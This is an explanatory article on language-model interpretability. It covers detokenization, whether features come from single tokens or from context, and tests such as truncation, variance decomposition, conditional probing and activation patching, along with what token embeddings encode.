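# Are language-model features stored in individual tokens by default? Detokenization and the tests that tell token from context

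## How a feature gets into a token's vector

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, fixed pieces that are each a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its layers update that vector one after another. Researchers look in these vectors for features, which are properties of the input such as "this is a country" or "this is frightening".

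A feature that appears at a word may come with the token, so that the word has it in every text, or the model may have computed it from the passage. Its value in the vector can be the same in both cases, but its origin affects what we can conclude about the model. A "danger" feature that comes with the word "bomb" is like an entry in a word list, while one computed from the passage could distinguish a bomb threat from a film review.

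When a word or name spans several tokens, models join the pieces, mostly in their early layers, so that the last piece ends up with a vector for the whole word or name. This is called detokenization. It needs context, because the last piece has to receive information from the pieces before it, but the resulting vector behaves much like one the model had stored for that word or name.

### From text to vectors

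A tokenizer with an entry for each word in "Michael Jackson sat at the table" turns the sentence into six tokens, at positions 1 to 6. The number of entries is limited (GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257), so rarer words are split into pieces. The same word can also be tokenized in more than one way. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the example of "table", which can be one token or the pair "ta" and "ble". They force such splits because the vector for the unsplit word then shows what vector the model should produce from the pieces.

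Each token has its own row in a large table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token embedding. Training sets the rows, which then stay fixed, so "table" has the same embedding in a furniture catalogue as in a statistics textbook. In Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, each row has 4,096 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*). Llama 2 instead brings in position through attention.

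The layers follow the transformer design of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward network), and each part adds its output to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. For position $i$ after layer $L$:

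$$x_i^{L} = e(t_i) + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}\right)$$

Here $e(t_i)$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ (plus the position vector, in a model such as GPT-2), $a_i^{l}$ is what attention adds in layer $l$, and $m_i^{l}$ is what the MLP adds.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

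$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}$$

The weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ sum to one and set how much each position contributes. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head takes from a position and how it writes that information. Because $j \le i$, "Jackson" can receive information from "Michael" but not the reverse, so a representation of the full name can form only at "Jackson" or later.

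The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (these numbers are the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix, without summing over positions. The 2017 paper specifies that this network "is applied to each position separately and identically", so if "table" has the same vector going into an MLP in two different texts, it has the same vector coming out.

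Each block works on a copy of the stream rescaled by layer normalization. This step mixes nothing between positions, but it divides each vector by its overall spread, so a term's effect on later blocks depends on how large the other terms are. Terms can also cancel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what they take in. The embedding of "table" is therefore always a term in the sum at position 6, but it may not be recoverable after twenty layers.

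### Features as directions, and the tools for finding them

Most work in this area treats a feature as a direction in the space of these vectors. The feature's strength at a position is the projection of the residual stream onto that direction. Since the stream is a sum, the projection splits into one contribution from the embedding and one from each attention block and MLP. A model may hold far more features than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition, and it is one reason single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

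A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. To build theirs, Busigin and Pinter average the vectors in each of two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. They then score new vectors by their projection onto the difference. If a probe works, the information is present in the vector, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a vector from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the second run finish. Busigin and Pinter, for instance, copied the output of one attention block from a run on "po" + "or" into a run on "err" + "or". The vector near the end of the second run then resembled the one for "poor".

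A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Researchers read the texts on which a direction is active and give it a label, such as "furniture". The label describes when the direction is active but not how it got into the vector.

### Three routes into the vector

The sum above allows a feature three ways in, which differ in how much of the text the model needs.

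A token-default feature depends only on the current token. If "table" scores high on "furniture" in every text, the feature is token-default. The feature may be in the embedding before any layer runs, or MLPs may add it. A first-layer MLP can take the vector for "table" and write "furniture" along a direction in which the embedding had no component. The result is the same every time because the calculation uses nothing from the rest of the sentence. So a researcher who doesn't find a feature in the embedding table has ruled out the embedding as its source, but hasn't shown that the model built the feature from context.

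A phrase-default feature depends on the last few tokens together and on nothing before them. For example, when "table" is split into "ta" + "ble", the embedding of "ble" cannot supply "furniture", because "ble" also ends "cable" and "stable". Attention has to bring information from "ta" to the last position. Similarly, "Jackson" is the surname of both a president and a film director, so "this is a singer" becomes available at "Jackson" only after attention brings in information from "Michael".

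A context-built feature can change while the token, or the phrase, stays the same. "Table" is a piece of furniture in "sat at the table" and a grid of numbers in "the results are in the table". *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter case, a neuron that appears to be active on a number when, and only when, the number counts people. Attention only reaches backwards, so when the model processes "twelve" it has no access to the noun that follows, and has to use the earlier text to determine whether the number counts people.

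These definitions concern what a feature depends on, which can't be determined just from whether an MLP or attention produced it. An MLP takes only its own position as input, but by the third or fourth layer attention has written information from other positions into that input, so the MLP's output can depend on the whole passage. Attention does not always bring in context. Kamoda and colleagues found a head in the first layer of GPT-2 that mostly attends to its own position, which amounts to transforming the token in place.

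Depth is also an unreliable guide, because a feature that appears in the first layers may come from context rather than from the token. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, an analysis of GPT-2 Small, identifies first-layer neurons that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. Several heads with broad, nearly content-independent attention together produce a rough summary of the preceding words, a "bag of words", and neurons in the first MLP detect these properties from it.

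The boundary between a phrase and its wider context is also a matter of degree. "Star Wars" is clearly a unit, and "break a leg" probably is too, but no specific number of tokens separates a phrase from a passage. Real measurements are also never perfectly constant, so in practice a feature counts as token-default or phrase-default if it barely changes when the preceding text does.

To say that tokens hold features "by default" can mean that a token gives a feature a certain value unless earlier context changes it, or that tokens fix most of a model's features. Evidence for one claim does not settle the other. A token may have a clear default value for a feature that context regularly overrides, and by the definition above that feature is context-built even though the token can produce it without context. Confirming a hundred token-default features would not show what share of the model's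 features they represent.

### Detokenization

The term "de-tokenization" comes from *Softmax Linear Units*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models with a modified activation function that made neurons easier to interpret, and examined what neurons in different layers responded to. They found neurons in early layers that seemed to map the artificial structure of tokens onto something more meaningful. One was active on the token "ing" when it followed "Trend" to form "Trending".

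They used "detokenization" more broadly than is now common, to include neurons that separate the same token in different settings. For example, three early neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none of them responded to the English verb. Other neurons distinguished the character "<" in Python code, in chat logs and in HTML. In the terms used above, the "Trending" neuron is phrase-default and the "die" neurons are context-built. Kamoda and colleagues recount that later authors used the term for the hypothesis that a model first combines local context into coherent entities, and it now mostly refers to joining tokens together.

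The original observations were informal. The team chose examples during open-ended exploration of its own modified models, and had made almost no progress on early neurons in ordinary models. It judged whether neurons were interpretable mainly from their strongest activations, and has since warned that these provide little information about the weaker ones. Better evidence that models join tokens, and that joining them produces something like a stored word, came later from standard models.

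*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) took words that are single tokens, split them at random into two to five pieces, and compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. In Llama 2-7B, the nearest row at layer 15 was that of the whole word in more than 80% of cases. In the running example, the vector at "ble" comes to resemble the embedding of "table", a token that is not in the input. In the main experiment, the input also included the 100 tokens of text before the word. Without them, the trend was similar and the success rate slightly lower, so the result depends mostly on the pieces and only a little on wider context.

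Words that have no single token have no row to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector from the last piece and inserted it, as if it were an embedding, into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original multi-token word 64% of the time, although its training had never included such a vector as an input. They then turned these vectors into new vocabulary entries by mapping them linearly into the embedding space and briefly training a correction to the new entries, with the model's own weights frozen. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9% with these entries, 52.2% for the unmodified model, and 47.3% with entries made by averaging the embeddings of the pieces. The joined vector therefore contains something that the individual pieces do not.

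Detokenization therefore falls between token features and context features. It uses context, so a test that only checks whether attention was involved would group "ta" + "ble" with the features that a model infers from a passage. But its result is closer to a lookup, and the model's weights partly determine which pieces belong together before it processes any text. Kamoda and colleagues used GPT-2's weights alone to compute which earlier tokens one first-layer head favours when the current token is "Jackson", and "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" ranked at the top.

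Busigin and Pinter tested how much the surrounding text matters at this stage. They trained a probe on split words in isolation to predict whether the model would join the pieces successfully, then applied it to different words inside Wikipedia sentences. In Llama 2-7B, the probe's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deeper in the network, the same probe did much worse, as information from the rest of the sentence accumulated at the last piece. The vector at "ble" behaves like a default for "table" for a few layers, then takes in context like any other token's vector.

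When a model combines several tokens into one word or name, the last token's vector can also lose information about the individual tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained probes to recover the preceding tokens from the vector at the end of a name or a split word. Information about the earlier tokens, and about the current one, became harder to recover by around layer 10, although they had expected the vector at "Wars" to hold a good record of "Star". They suggest that this erasure is a sign of an implicit vocabulary, in which the model treats sequences such as "n" + "ort" + "he" + "astern" as single items. Ordinary tokens are similar, since the embedding of "table" doesn't have to record that the word contains "ta".

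About 23% of the multi-token words that Kaplan and colleagues tested did not decode correctly from any layer. They take this as a hint that the model's implicit vocabulary has no entry for those words, though the prompt could also have failed to make the model repeat them. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given text one character at a time still recover a substantial fraction of the usual word tokens in their internal vectors. The measure counts a word as recovered if it shows up anywhere in the sequence, even outside its own letters, so the true rate may be lower.

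## Tests that separate the token from its context

Most of these tests start with a known feature direction $d$ in the residual stream. The reading at each token position is $r = x \cdot d$, where $x$ is the residual stream vector at that position. The researcher then has to find out what makes the reading vary.

### Project the embedding table onto the feature

The quickest test, which requires no input text, is to compute the dot product of $d$ with every row of the embedding matrix and sort the vocabulary by the result. If "chair", "table" and "sofa" rank highest for a direction labelled "furniture", the embeddings already write that feature into the residual stream, and the layers only need to preserve it.

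A low score rules out only the embedding as the source of the feature, since an MLP may still add it. The direction may also come from layer 20, where the model could represent furniture with a different direction than the embedding table does.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, adapt the projection to transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to imitate an MLP, producing the MLP's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector $f_{enc}$, which sets how strongly the feature responds to the input, and a decoder vector $f_{dec}$, which the feature adds to the output. With $W_E$ as the embedding matrix, arranged with one column per token, the "de-embedding" of a feature is

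$$W_E^{T} f_{enc}$$

This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, the direct effect of its embedding on the feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. The ranking doesn't account for the feature's threshold, so a high-ranking token may still be too weak to activate the feature on its own.

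The de-embedding also covers only the direct path. For a first-layer feature, little besides one attention block lies between the embedding and the encoder. By the ninth layer, eight MLPs have had a chance to rewrite the token. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also trace indirect paths. If an earlier feature $i$ has activation $z_i$, its contribution to a later feature $k$ at the same position is

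$$z_i \left( f_{dec}^{\,i} \cdot f_{enc}^{\,k} \right)$$

The part in brackets depends only on weights. A researcher can use it to list the first-layer features that feed a later feature, and then de-embed them. This can reveal a token feature that the first MLP computes, which the plain projection would miss.

They tried the method in blind case studies, working out what a ninth-layer feature of GPT-2 Small responds to without reading any text that activates it. In one case, the strongest contributions from the current position came from first-layer features for semicolons. Paths through attention led to an opening bracket, surnames, and years such as 1973 and 1967. They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons inside citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly were semicolons of this kind, such as the one in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The paths at the current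 position alone would have suggested a feature for semicolons in general.

### Run the token on its own

In a single-token run, the model gets a start marker and one token, and the researcher reads the feature after every layer. Because the MLPs run, this test also detects features that they compute from the token. If the furniture feature has the same value on "table" here as in a wide range of ordinary texts, it is very probably token-default. A high value in the single-token run by itself shows only that the token has a default value, which context may still override.

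A single-token run is not quite free of context either. An attention head's weights sum to one, so a head that would normally attend to the previous word has to attend to the start marker or the token itself. One-word texts are also rare in training, and part of the measured activation may reflect the start of a document. Subtracting the average over many single-token runs removes what they all share. For a piece such as "ble", the run shows how the model handles a fragment that almost nobody writes alone, so the input should be the whole word instead.

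A single-token run can also serve as the baseline when a researcher wants to divide a vector into a token part and a context part. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, used the raw embedding for this purpose, and the choice affects what the results mean. The paper investigates when a simple linear map can replace an MLP. Balogh trained a small classifier, called a gate, to predict from the MLP's input $x_i$ whether the replacement would do little harm at that position. To find out what the gate relies on, he subtracted the token's embedding $e_i$, including its position vector, and treated the remainder as the contribution of context:

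$$c_i = x_i - e_i$$

In GPT-2 Medium, the embedding part had a length (norm) of about 3.1. The remainder grew in length from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23 (counting from 0), and its cosine with the embedding was about −0.35. Balogh infers that context increasingly dominates the stream and overwrites the token's identity.

These numbers can't support that inference, because the remainder includes everything the layers have added, even what MLPs compute from the token alone. If the first MLP writes "furniture" at "table" in every text, the subtraction counts "furniture" as context. One full layer has already run before layer 1, so some of the 6.3 could be the token's own embedding, transformed.

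Layer normalization may distort the figures further. Balogh describes collecting MLP inputs after this step. If the subtraction used the same vectors, it took an embedding at its original scale away from a sum at a different scale. Suppose that normalization simply multiplies the stream by $s$, and call everything the layers have added $u$. Then

$$c = s(e + u) - e = (s-1)\,e + s\,u$$

When $s$ is below 1, the remainder points partly against the embedding even if no layer wrote anything against it. A negative cosine could therefore come from the change of scale.

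The gate results have the same weakness. At layer 23, the gate scored 0.609 with the full input, 0.605 with the remainder and 0.567 with the embedding, where 0.5 is chance. At layer 1, all three scores were between 0.533 and 0.538. The remainder can contain the token's identity in processed form, so its good score doesn't show that the token is irrelevant. A gate that used what Balogh labels "token type" scored 0.607 at layer 23, almost the same as the gate that used the remainder.

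Balogh also has evidence that doesn't rely on the subtraction. He listed 221 tokens for which the linear replacement at layer 12 was harmful on average in one set of Wikipedia articles, then measured the same tokens elsewhere. In other Wikipedia articles, 149 of them appeared, and the replacement was still harmful for only 47. The correlation between the old and new harm was 0.041 in those articles and −0.062 in fiction. This is better support for the view that the harm depends on context, though some averages may include as few as ten occurrences. The harm was below about 0.003 at half of all positions in that layer but above 0.45 at one in twenty, so a few extreme values could distort an average of ten. The harm from replacing an MLP is also a different kind of property from a feature such as "furniture".

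Subtracting the vector that the same layer produces when the model runs on the token alone would fix the main fault. Whatever the MLPs derive from the token without context would then count as information from the token.

### Cut the context to the last few tokens

Truncation extends the single-token run. The researcher keeps only the last $n$ tokens and raises $n$ until the reading stops changing. A "singer" reading at "Jackson" is phrase-default if it jumps when "Michael" is restored and then stays the same as earlier tokens are added, and context-built if it is still changing when the fiftieth token is restored.

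In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied truncation to whole vectors to test whether early layers specialise in nearby text. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, and arbitrary passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. They recorded the vector at a token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last few tokens, and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

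Vectors at different tokens often share a large common component, which makes any two of them look alike. The team therefore subtracted the mean vector over all tokens, $\bar{x}$, before comparing:

$$\cos\left(x_{\text{full}} - \bar{x},\; x_{\text{cut}} - \bar{x}\right)$$

With five tokens kept, the similarity was high in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then roughly levelled off, with a small rise in the final layer. It never reached 1, so even the early layers contained some information from further back. With ten tokens kept, the similarity usually stayed below 1 too.

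With only the current token and a start marker kept, similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even straight after the first layer. The preceding four tokens therefore change the vector a lot almost at once, which fits with detokenization. This counts against the explanation that similarity is high in early layers because the current token dominates the vector and each layer changes it only a little. It also means that a vector from an early layer is a poor stand-in for the token by itself.

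It is less certain that early layers specialise in nearby text. The curves for five and ten tokens fall over the same layers, as they would if early layers took in context from every distance and nearer tokens mattered more. The team replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, and that their claim was about text perhaps a hundred tokens back. Telling the two explanations apart would require cutting the context at longer distances.

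The averages also hide large differences between kinds of token. After the first layer, with ten tokens kept, similarity was substantially lower for punctuation and noticeably lower for common words such as "the", "of" and "they", but extremely high for the remaining alphabetic tokens, which include word fragments. The team guesses that the model has to join a fragment to its neighbours before it can do much else with it, but can start longer-range processing of a common word or a comma immediately. They add that a model may store a summary of the preceding clause at a comma, and that it sometimes directs spare attention to an early full stop and gives it an unusually large vector. Truncation can make a model treat an ordinary full stop this way, by moving it near the start of the text.

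The result for common words needs some caution. The team picked these words from tokens with unusually low similarity, which partly explains the group's low average.

A cosine for the whole vector can also hide a change in one feature. The team suggests squaring the cosine to estimate roughly how much two vectors share, so 0.9 corresponds to about 81%. The feature of interest could lie entirely in the other 19%. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Five tokens of text will often contain no spelling that differs between the two, so cutting the text to that length could change this neuron's activation while barely changing the whole vector. To test a particular feature, the researcher should compare the readings along $d$ in the full and shortened runs.

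### Vary the context, then vary the token

A researcher can also replace the context instead of truncating it. The researcher puts the same token after many different texts and records how much the reading changes, then keeps the texts fixed and varies the token. Because attention only reaches backwards, the reading at a token doesn't depend on what follows it, so the researcher can put every token in one list after every text in another and get a complete grid of readings.

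For token $t$ after text $c$, each reading divides into four parts:

$$r_{tc} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_c + \gamma_{tc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the whole grid. The token effect $\alpha_t$ is the average for token $t$ minus $\mu$, and the context effect $\beta_c$ is the average for text $c$ minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{tc}$ is the remainder, which is specific to that pairing of token and text. Each effect's share is the sum of its squared values over all cells, divided by the total for all three effects.

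In an invented example, the readings in two contexts are 4 and 5 for token A, and 0 and 1 for token B. The overall mean is 2.5. A averages 4.5 and B averages 0.5, so the token effects are +2 and −2. The context averages are 2 and 3, so the context effects are −0.5 and +0.5. The mean plus these effects gives every reading exactly, so there is no interaction. Over the four readings, the squared effects sum to 16 for the token and 1 for the context, or 94% and 6% of the total.

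Now suppose the feature is "grid of numbers", A is "table", B is "chair", the first text describes a kitchen and the second describes a survey. In this example, also with invented numbers, the feature reads 0 on "table" in the kitchen text and 4 in the survey text, and 0 on "chair" in both. The mean is 1, and the token and context effects are all +1 or −1. For "table" in the kitchen text, the mean and these effects predict 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but the reading is 0, so the interaction is −1. The interaction is also +1 or −1 in the other cells, so token, context and interaction each account for a third of the total.

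| Invented readings | Token | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4, 5; B: 0, 1 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| A: 0, 4; B: 0, 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A: 0, 4; nine other tokens: 0, 0 | 47% | 5% | 47% |

The second row describes a context-built feature, since the feature's reading on the same token, "table", goes from 0 to 4. The token still accounts for a third of the variation, because "chair" can't have the feature. A feature can therefore have a large token share without being token-default.

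The last row adds eight words whose reading is always 0. The context share falls from 33% to 5%, although the model processes "table" exactly as before. Because the shares depend on which tokens and texts are selected, a researcher should also report the range of readings for each token. The interaction also involves context, and it can be large even when the context effect is near zero.

The arithmetic works this neatly only when every token appears after every text. In ordinary text, certain words tend to appear in certain contexts, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Balogh first thought that his gate separated function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words, because its direction correlated with that distinction, with values from 0.18 to 0.62 across layers. But when he compared function-word status with how much replacing the MLP actually hurt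 the model's predictions, the correlation was 0.002 at layer 1 and 0.05 at layer 23. He attributes the apparent effect to the systematically different contexts in which function words appear. A full grid avoids this problem but contains unnatural combinations, such as "sat at the" followed by "because", on which the model may behave oddly.

When the tokenizer splits words into pieces, the grid needs to use the whole word as the factor instead of the last token. Suppose a furniture feature has a value of 4 for "table" and 0 for "cable" after any text, and the tokenizer splits the words into "ta" + "ble" and "ca" + "ble". The last token is "ble" in both, so treating it as the factor gives a token effect of zero and counts the whole difference between the words as context, although the text before the word has no influence. With the whole word as the factor, 100% of the variation is attributed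 to the word.

The researcher should therefore take the reading at the word's last piece, with the complete word as one factor and the text before it as the other. The same goes for a name such as "Michael Jackson". In a model that adds position vectors, the preceding texts may also need to differ in length so that the last pieces of long and short words fall at the same position.

### Train and test the probe on different words

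The tests so far start with a direction that has already been found. If that direction comes from a probe, the probe may have learned a list of words. For example, if "table" appears in both the training and test sentences, a probe for "furniture" can succeed by recognising that word. Researchers can prevent this by splitting the data by word, so that no word in the test set appears in training.

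Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used this division to look for abstract rules, mainly in the open model Qwen3. Their inputs were short sequences that follow a pattern, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which are both ABBA. The two vocabularies share no words. The researchers trained a probe to identify the pattern with one vocabulary, tested it with the other, and then swapped them. They trained a second probe to identify the visible token. The pattern probe transferred best in the middle layers, where the token was harder to recover.

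These probes were trained on what each layer adds to the residual stream. Lower accuracy for the token therefore means that the middle layers add less information about it, but the stream may still contain what earlier layers added.

A probe can transfer to new words even if the feature it reads doesn't come from context. For example, a probe for animals trained on "cat" and "dog" could succeed on "pig" and "horse" by relying entirely on a direction that the four embeddings share. The design used by Zhang and colleagues rules this out because the pattern depends on how the words are arranged, so "cat" alone doesn't determine it. A test for context needs labels that vary while the word stays the same.

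Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure how easily a probe can memorise words. Each word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so "table" might always be 3 and "chair" always 1. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on these labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

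If the probe is almost as accurate on the random labels, its success on the real ones could be memorisation. A large gap between the two accuracies (high selectivity) makes that less likely, but the feature may still be token-default, since a simple probe can read a property that is already organised in the embeddings. Some researchers also run the probe on a model with random weights to measure how accurate it is without anything the model learned.

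Conditional probing comes closer to the question of origin. Hewitt and colleagues (2021) measure what a layer's vector $R$ adds to the prediction of a label $Y$ when the probe already has a baseline $B$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \rightarrow Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R)$$

$\mathcal V$ is a family of probes, for example all linear ones, and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average prediction loss a probe in this family can achieve with the given inputs. In practice, the researcher trains one probe on the embedding together with the layer's vector and another on the embedding with zeros in place of the vector, then compares their losses on new data. If the embedding already allows the best possible prediction, the difference is zero.

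Giving the probe both vectors matters because a layer can lose one kind of information while it gains another. For example, the vector at "table" may become less useful for recognising the word but more useful for recognising its meaning in the sentence. Separate probes on the embedding and on the layer might then score equally well, while a probe with both inputs can still show the gain.

When conditional probing uses the raw embedding as its baseline, it can mistake information computed from the token alone for information from context, as Balogh's subtraction can. For example, the first MLP may compute a feature from the token by a non-linear step that a linear probe on the embedding can't reproduce. The layer's vector then appears to add information, although no context was involved. Using the vector from a single-token run as the baseline $B$ removes most of this error. If a word is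 split into several tokens, the run needs to include all of them.

### Patch what attention brings in

Information from other positions reaches a token only through attention, so a researcher can intervene there. Activation patching usually uses two runs that end in the same token at the same position but give it different readings, such as "Michael Jackson sat at the table" and "The results are in the table". The researcher replaces the output of one attention block at "table" in the second run with the output from the first, then checks whether the furniture reading gets stronger.

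If it does, that block brings in information that affects the feature, though not necessarily the feature itself. For example, attention may bring in "somebody is sitting", and a later MLP may use that to compute "furniture".

Patching every attention block at "table" at once would reveal nothing new. The two runs start from the same embedding there and their MLPs apply the same calculation, so with the same attention outputs they must end up with the same vector. Patching layers and heads separately is more useful because it shows which ones carry the difference. To check for a token-default feature, the researcher can replace the attention outputs with their averages over many unrelated texts. If the feature keeps its value, it does not depend on the passage.

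Because some heads attend largely to their own position, the researcher also has to separate an attention output by source. Dunefsky and colleagues give a formula for the contribution of position $j$, through one head, to a transcoder feature at position $i$:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\left( \left(W_{OV}^{T} f_{enc}\right) \cdot x_j \right)$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight and $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ before that layer. Terms with $j < i$ come from earlier positions, and the term with $j = i$ comes from the current one.

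They applied this kind of analysis to GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 37. Features in the layer 10 MLP received their main input through one attention head in layer 9. When the team traced the connections back to the vocabulary, two-digit numbers ranked near the top. These numbers are candidates for the earlier year, so at the final "17", where the model makes its prediction, the features are built from context, even though the list resembles that of a token feature.

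The source position may hold information from earlier tokens. By the middle layers, the vector at a comma can contain a summary of the clause before it, so tracing a feature to the comma by patching identifies only the last step in the information's path. Context can also affect a feature by changing where a head attends, but the formula treats the attention weights as fixed and so doesn't explain that change.

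Patches on a single pair of texts can also be misleading. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a patch that shows a Polish-surname feature is important for a later feature. English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, and in other texts the Polish-surname feature might be active without affecting it. A general claim about the feature needs patches on many texts, including pairs in which the word stays the same and only the distant context changes.

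## Properties already present in the embedding table

What a probe can read from a row of the embedding table does not depend on the current passage. The row does reflect the contexts in which its token occurs in the training texts. *Probability Signature* (2025) derives mathematically how training changes a row, and concludes that the tokens that tend to come directly before and after a token have a large influence on its row. "France" and "Spain" have similar neighbours, so their rows can become similar without any definition of either.

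### Token frequency

Embeddings encode how common each token is. An analysis from before 2025 covered 18 open models and two small ones trained for the purpose. In each, linear regression found a direction $d$ for which the reading $e(t) \cdot d$ rose with the log of the token's frequency, typically with a correlation of about 0.9. The frequencies for the open models came from a public collection of web text, which only approximates their training data.

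A frequency direction may partly be a by-product of training. A token that almost never occurs gets almost no updates, so its row stays close to its random starting point and lacks the structure that training gives other rows. The direction could therefore partly reflect the difference between trained and barely trained rows.

Steering is one way to check whether the model uses the frequency direction. It involves adding a multiple of a direction to one of the model's internal vectors and looking for a change in the output. In GPT-2 Small, adding the frequency direction to the final vector had the expected effect. On a prompt where the top prediction was "Paris", steering towards rarer tokens eventually gave "Cologne", and steering towards common ones gave "London" and then "New". But this took much larger multiples than steering with other features usually does, which suggests the direction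 matters little to the model's predictions.

The test was narrow, though. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector $h$ with that token's row in an output table, the unembedding. GPT-2 uses its embedding table for this too, so adding $c\,d$ changes the score of token $t$ to

$$(h + c\,d) \cdot e(t) = h \cdot e(t) + c\,\big(d \cdot e(t)\big)$$

A correlation ignores scale, so $d \cdot e(t)$ can follow frequency closely and still differ so little between tokens that $c$ has to be very large. Because no layer runs after the addition, the experiment also can't show whether the layers use the frequency of the tokens they receive. A researcher could test that by removing the direction from the input embeddings and measuring how much worse the predictions get.

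### Tied input and output tables

Models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, use the same table to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. Token frequency is useful for scoring, since a common token is a reasonable guess in most contexts. Finding frequency information in a tied table therefore doesn't show that the model needs the frequency of the token it has just read.

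Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured whether a tied table is influenced more by its input role or its output role. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, one with a tied table and one with separate input and output tables. They fitted a linear map between each pair of tables and averaged the cosine similarity between matching rows. The tied table's similarity was 0.719 with the separate output table and 0.525 with the separate input table. Comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave 0.637 for the output table and 0.507 for the input table.

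The two OLMo versions also had somewhat different training data, which could explain part of the gap. Lopardo and colleagues tested the cause more directly. They found that early in the training of a tied model, most of the signal that changes the table came from its use at the output, and that strengthening the signal from its use at the input reduced the bias.

They also plotted each row's length early in training against the token's frequency. In the tied table and the separate output table, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. In the separate input table, the lengths had hardly changed from their starting values. However, the earlier regressions also gave high correlations for separate input tables, in some models higher than for the output tables, so frequency is not only an output property.

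Researchers can often avoid the problem by choosing an untied model. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied, and Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied.

### Spaces, length and letters

Tokenizers usually have separate entries for "table" with and without a leading space, which marks the start of a new word. Before 2025, MW and JB trained linear probes on the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*. The probes could detect a leading space and many other properties of a token's written form. This kind of structure does not require tied embeddings, since *Kronecker Embeddings* reports typographic clusters in both the tied and the untied models among the six it examined.

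A linear regression can also recover the number of characters in a token from its embedding. The small model Pythia-70m can predict line breaks in text with lines of roughly equal width, a task that seems to require token length. Yet removing the length direction from its embeddings had little or no effect on these predictions. In another model, a similar intervention did change where lines ended. Pythia-70m may encode length along several directions, in which case removing one wouldn't be enough.

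The evidence is stronger for letters. GPT-J receives "table" as a single token rather than as letters, but it can often spell the word. In 2022, Kaushal and Mahowald trained small non-linear networks to detect from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The networks' F1 scores ranged from about 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. MW and JB nearly matched these scores with linear probes.

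They then trained 26 probes for the first letter, one for each letter, and predicted the letter whose probe vector had the highest cosine similarity with the token's embedding. This was right for about 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens made of English letters. Those tokens probably include the ones used to train the probes, so memorisation may account for some of the accuracy. GPT-J itself was right for about 96.7% when prompted for the first letter.

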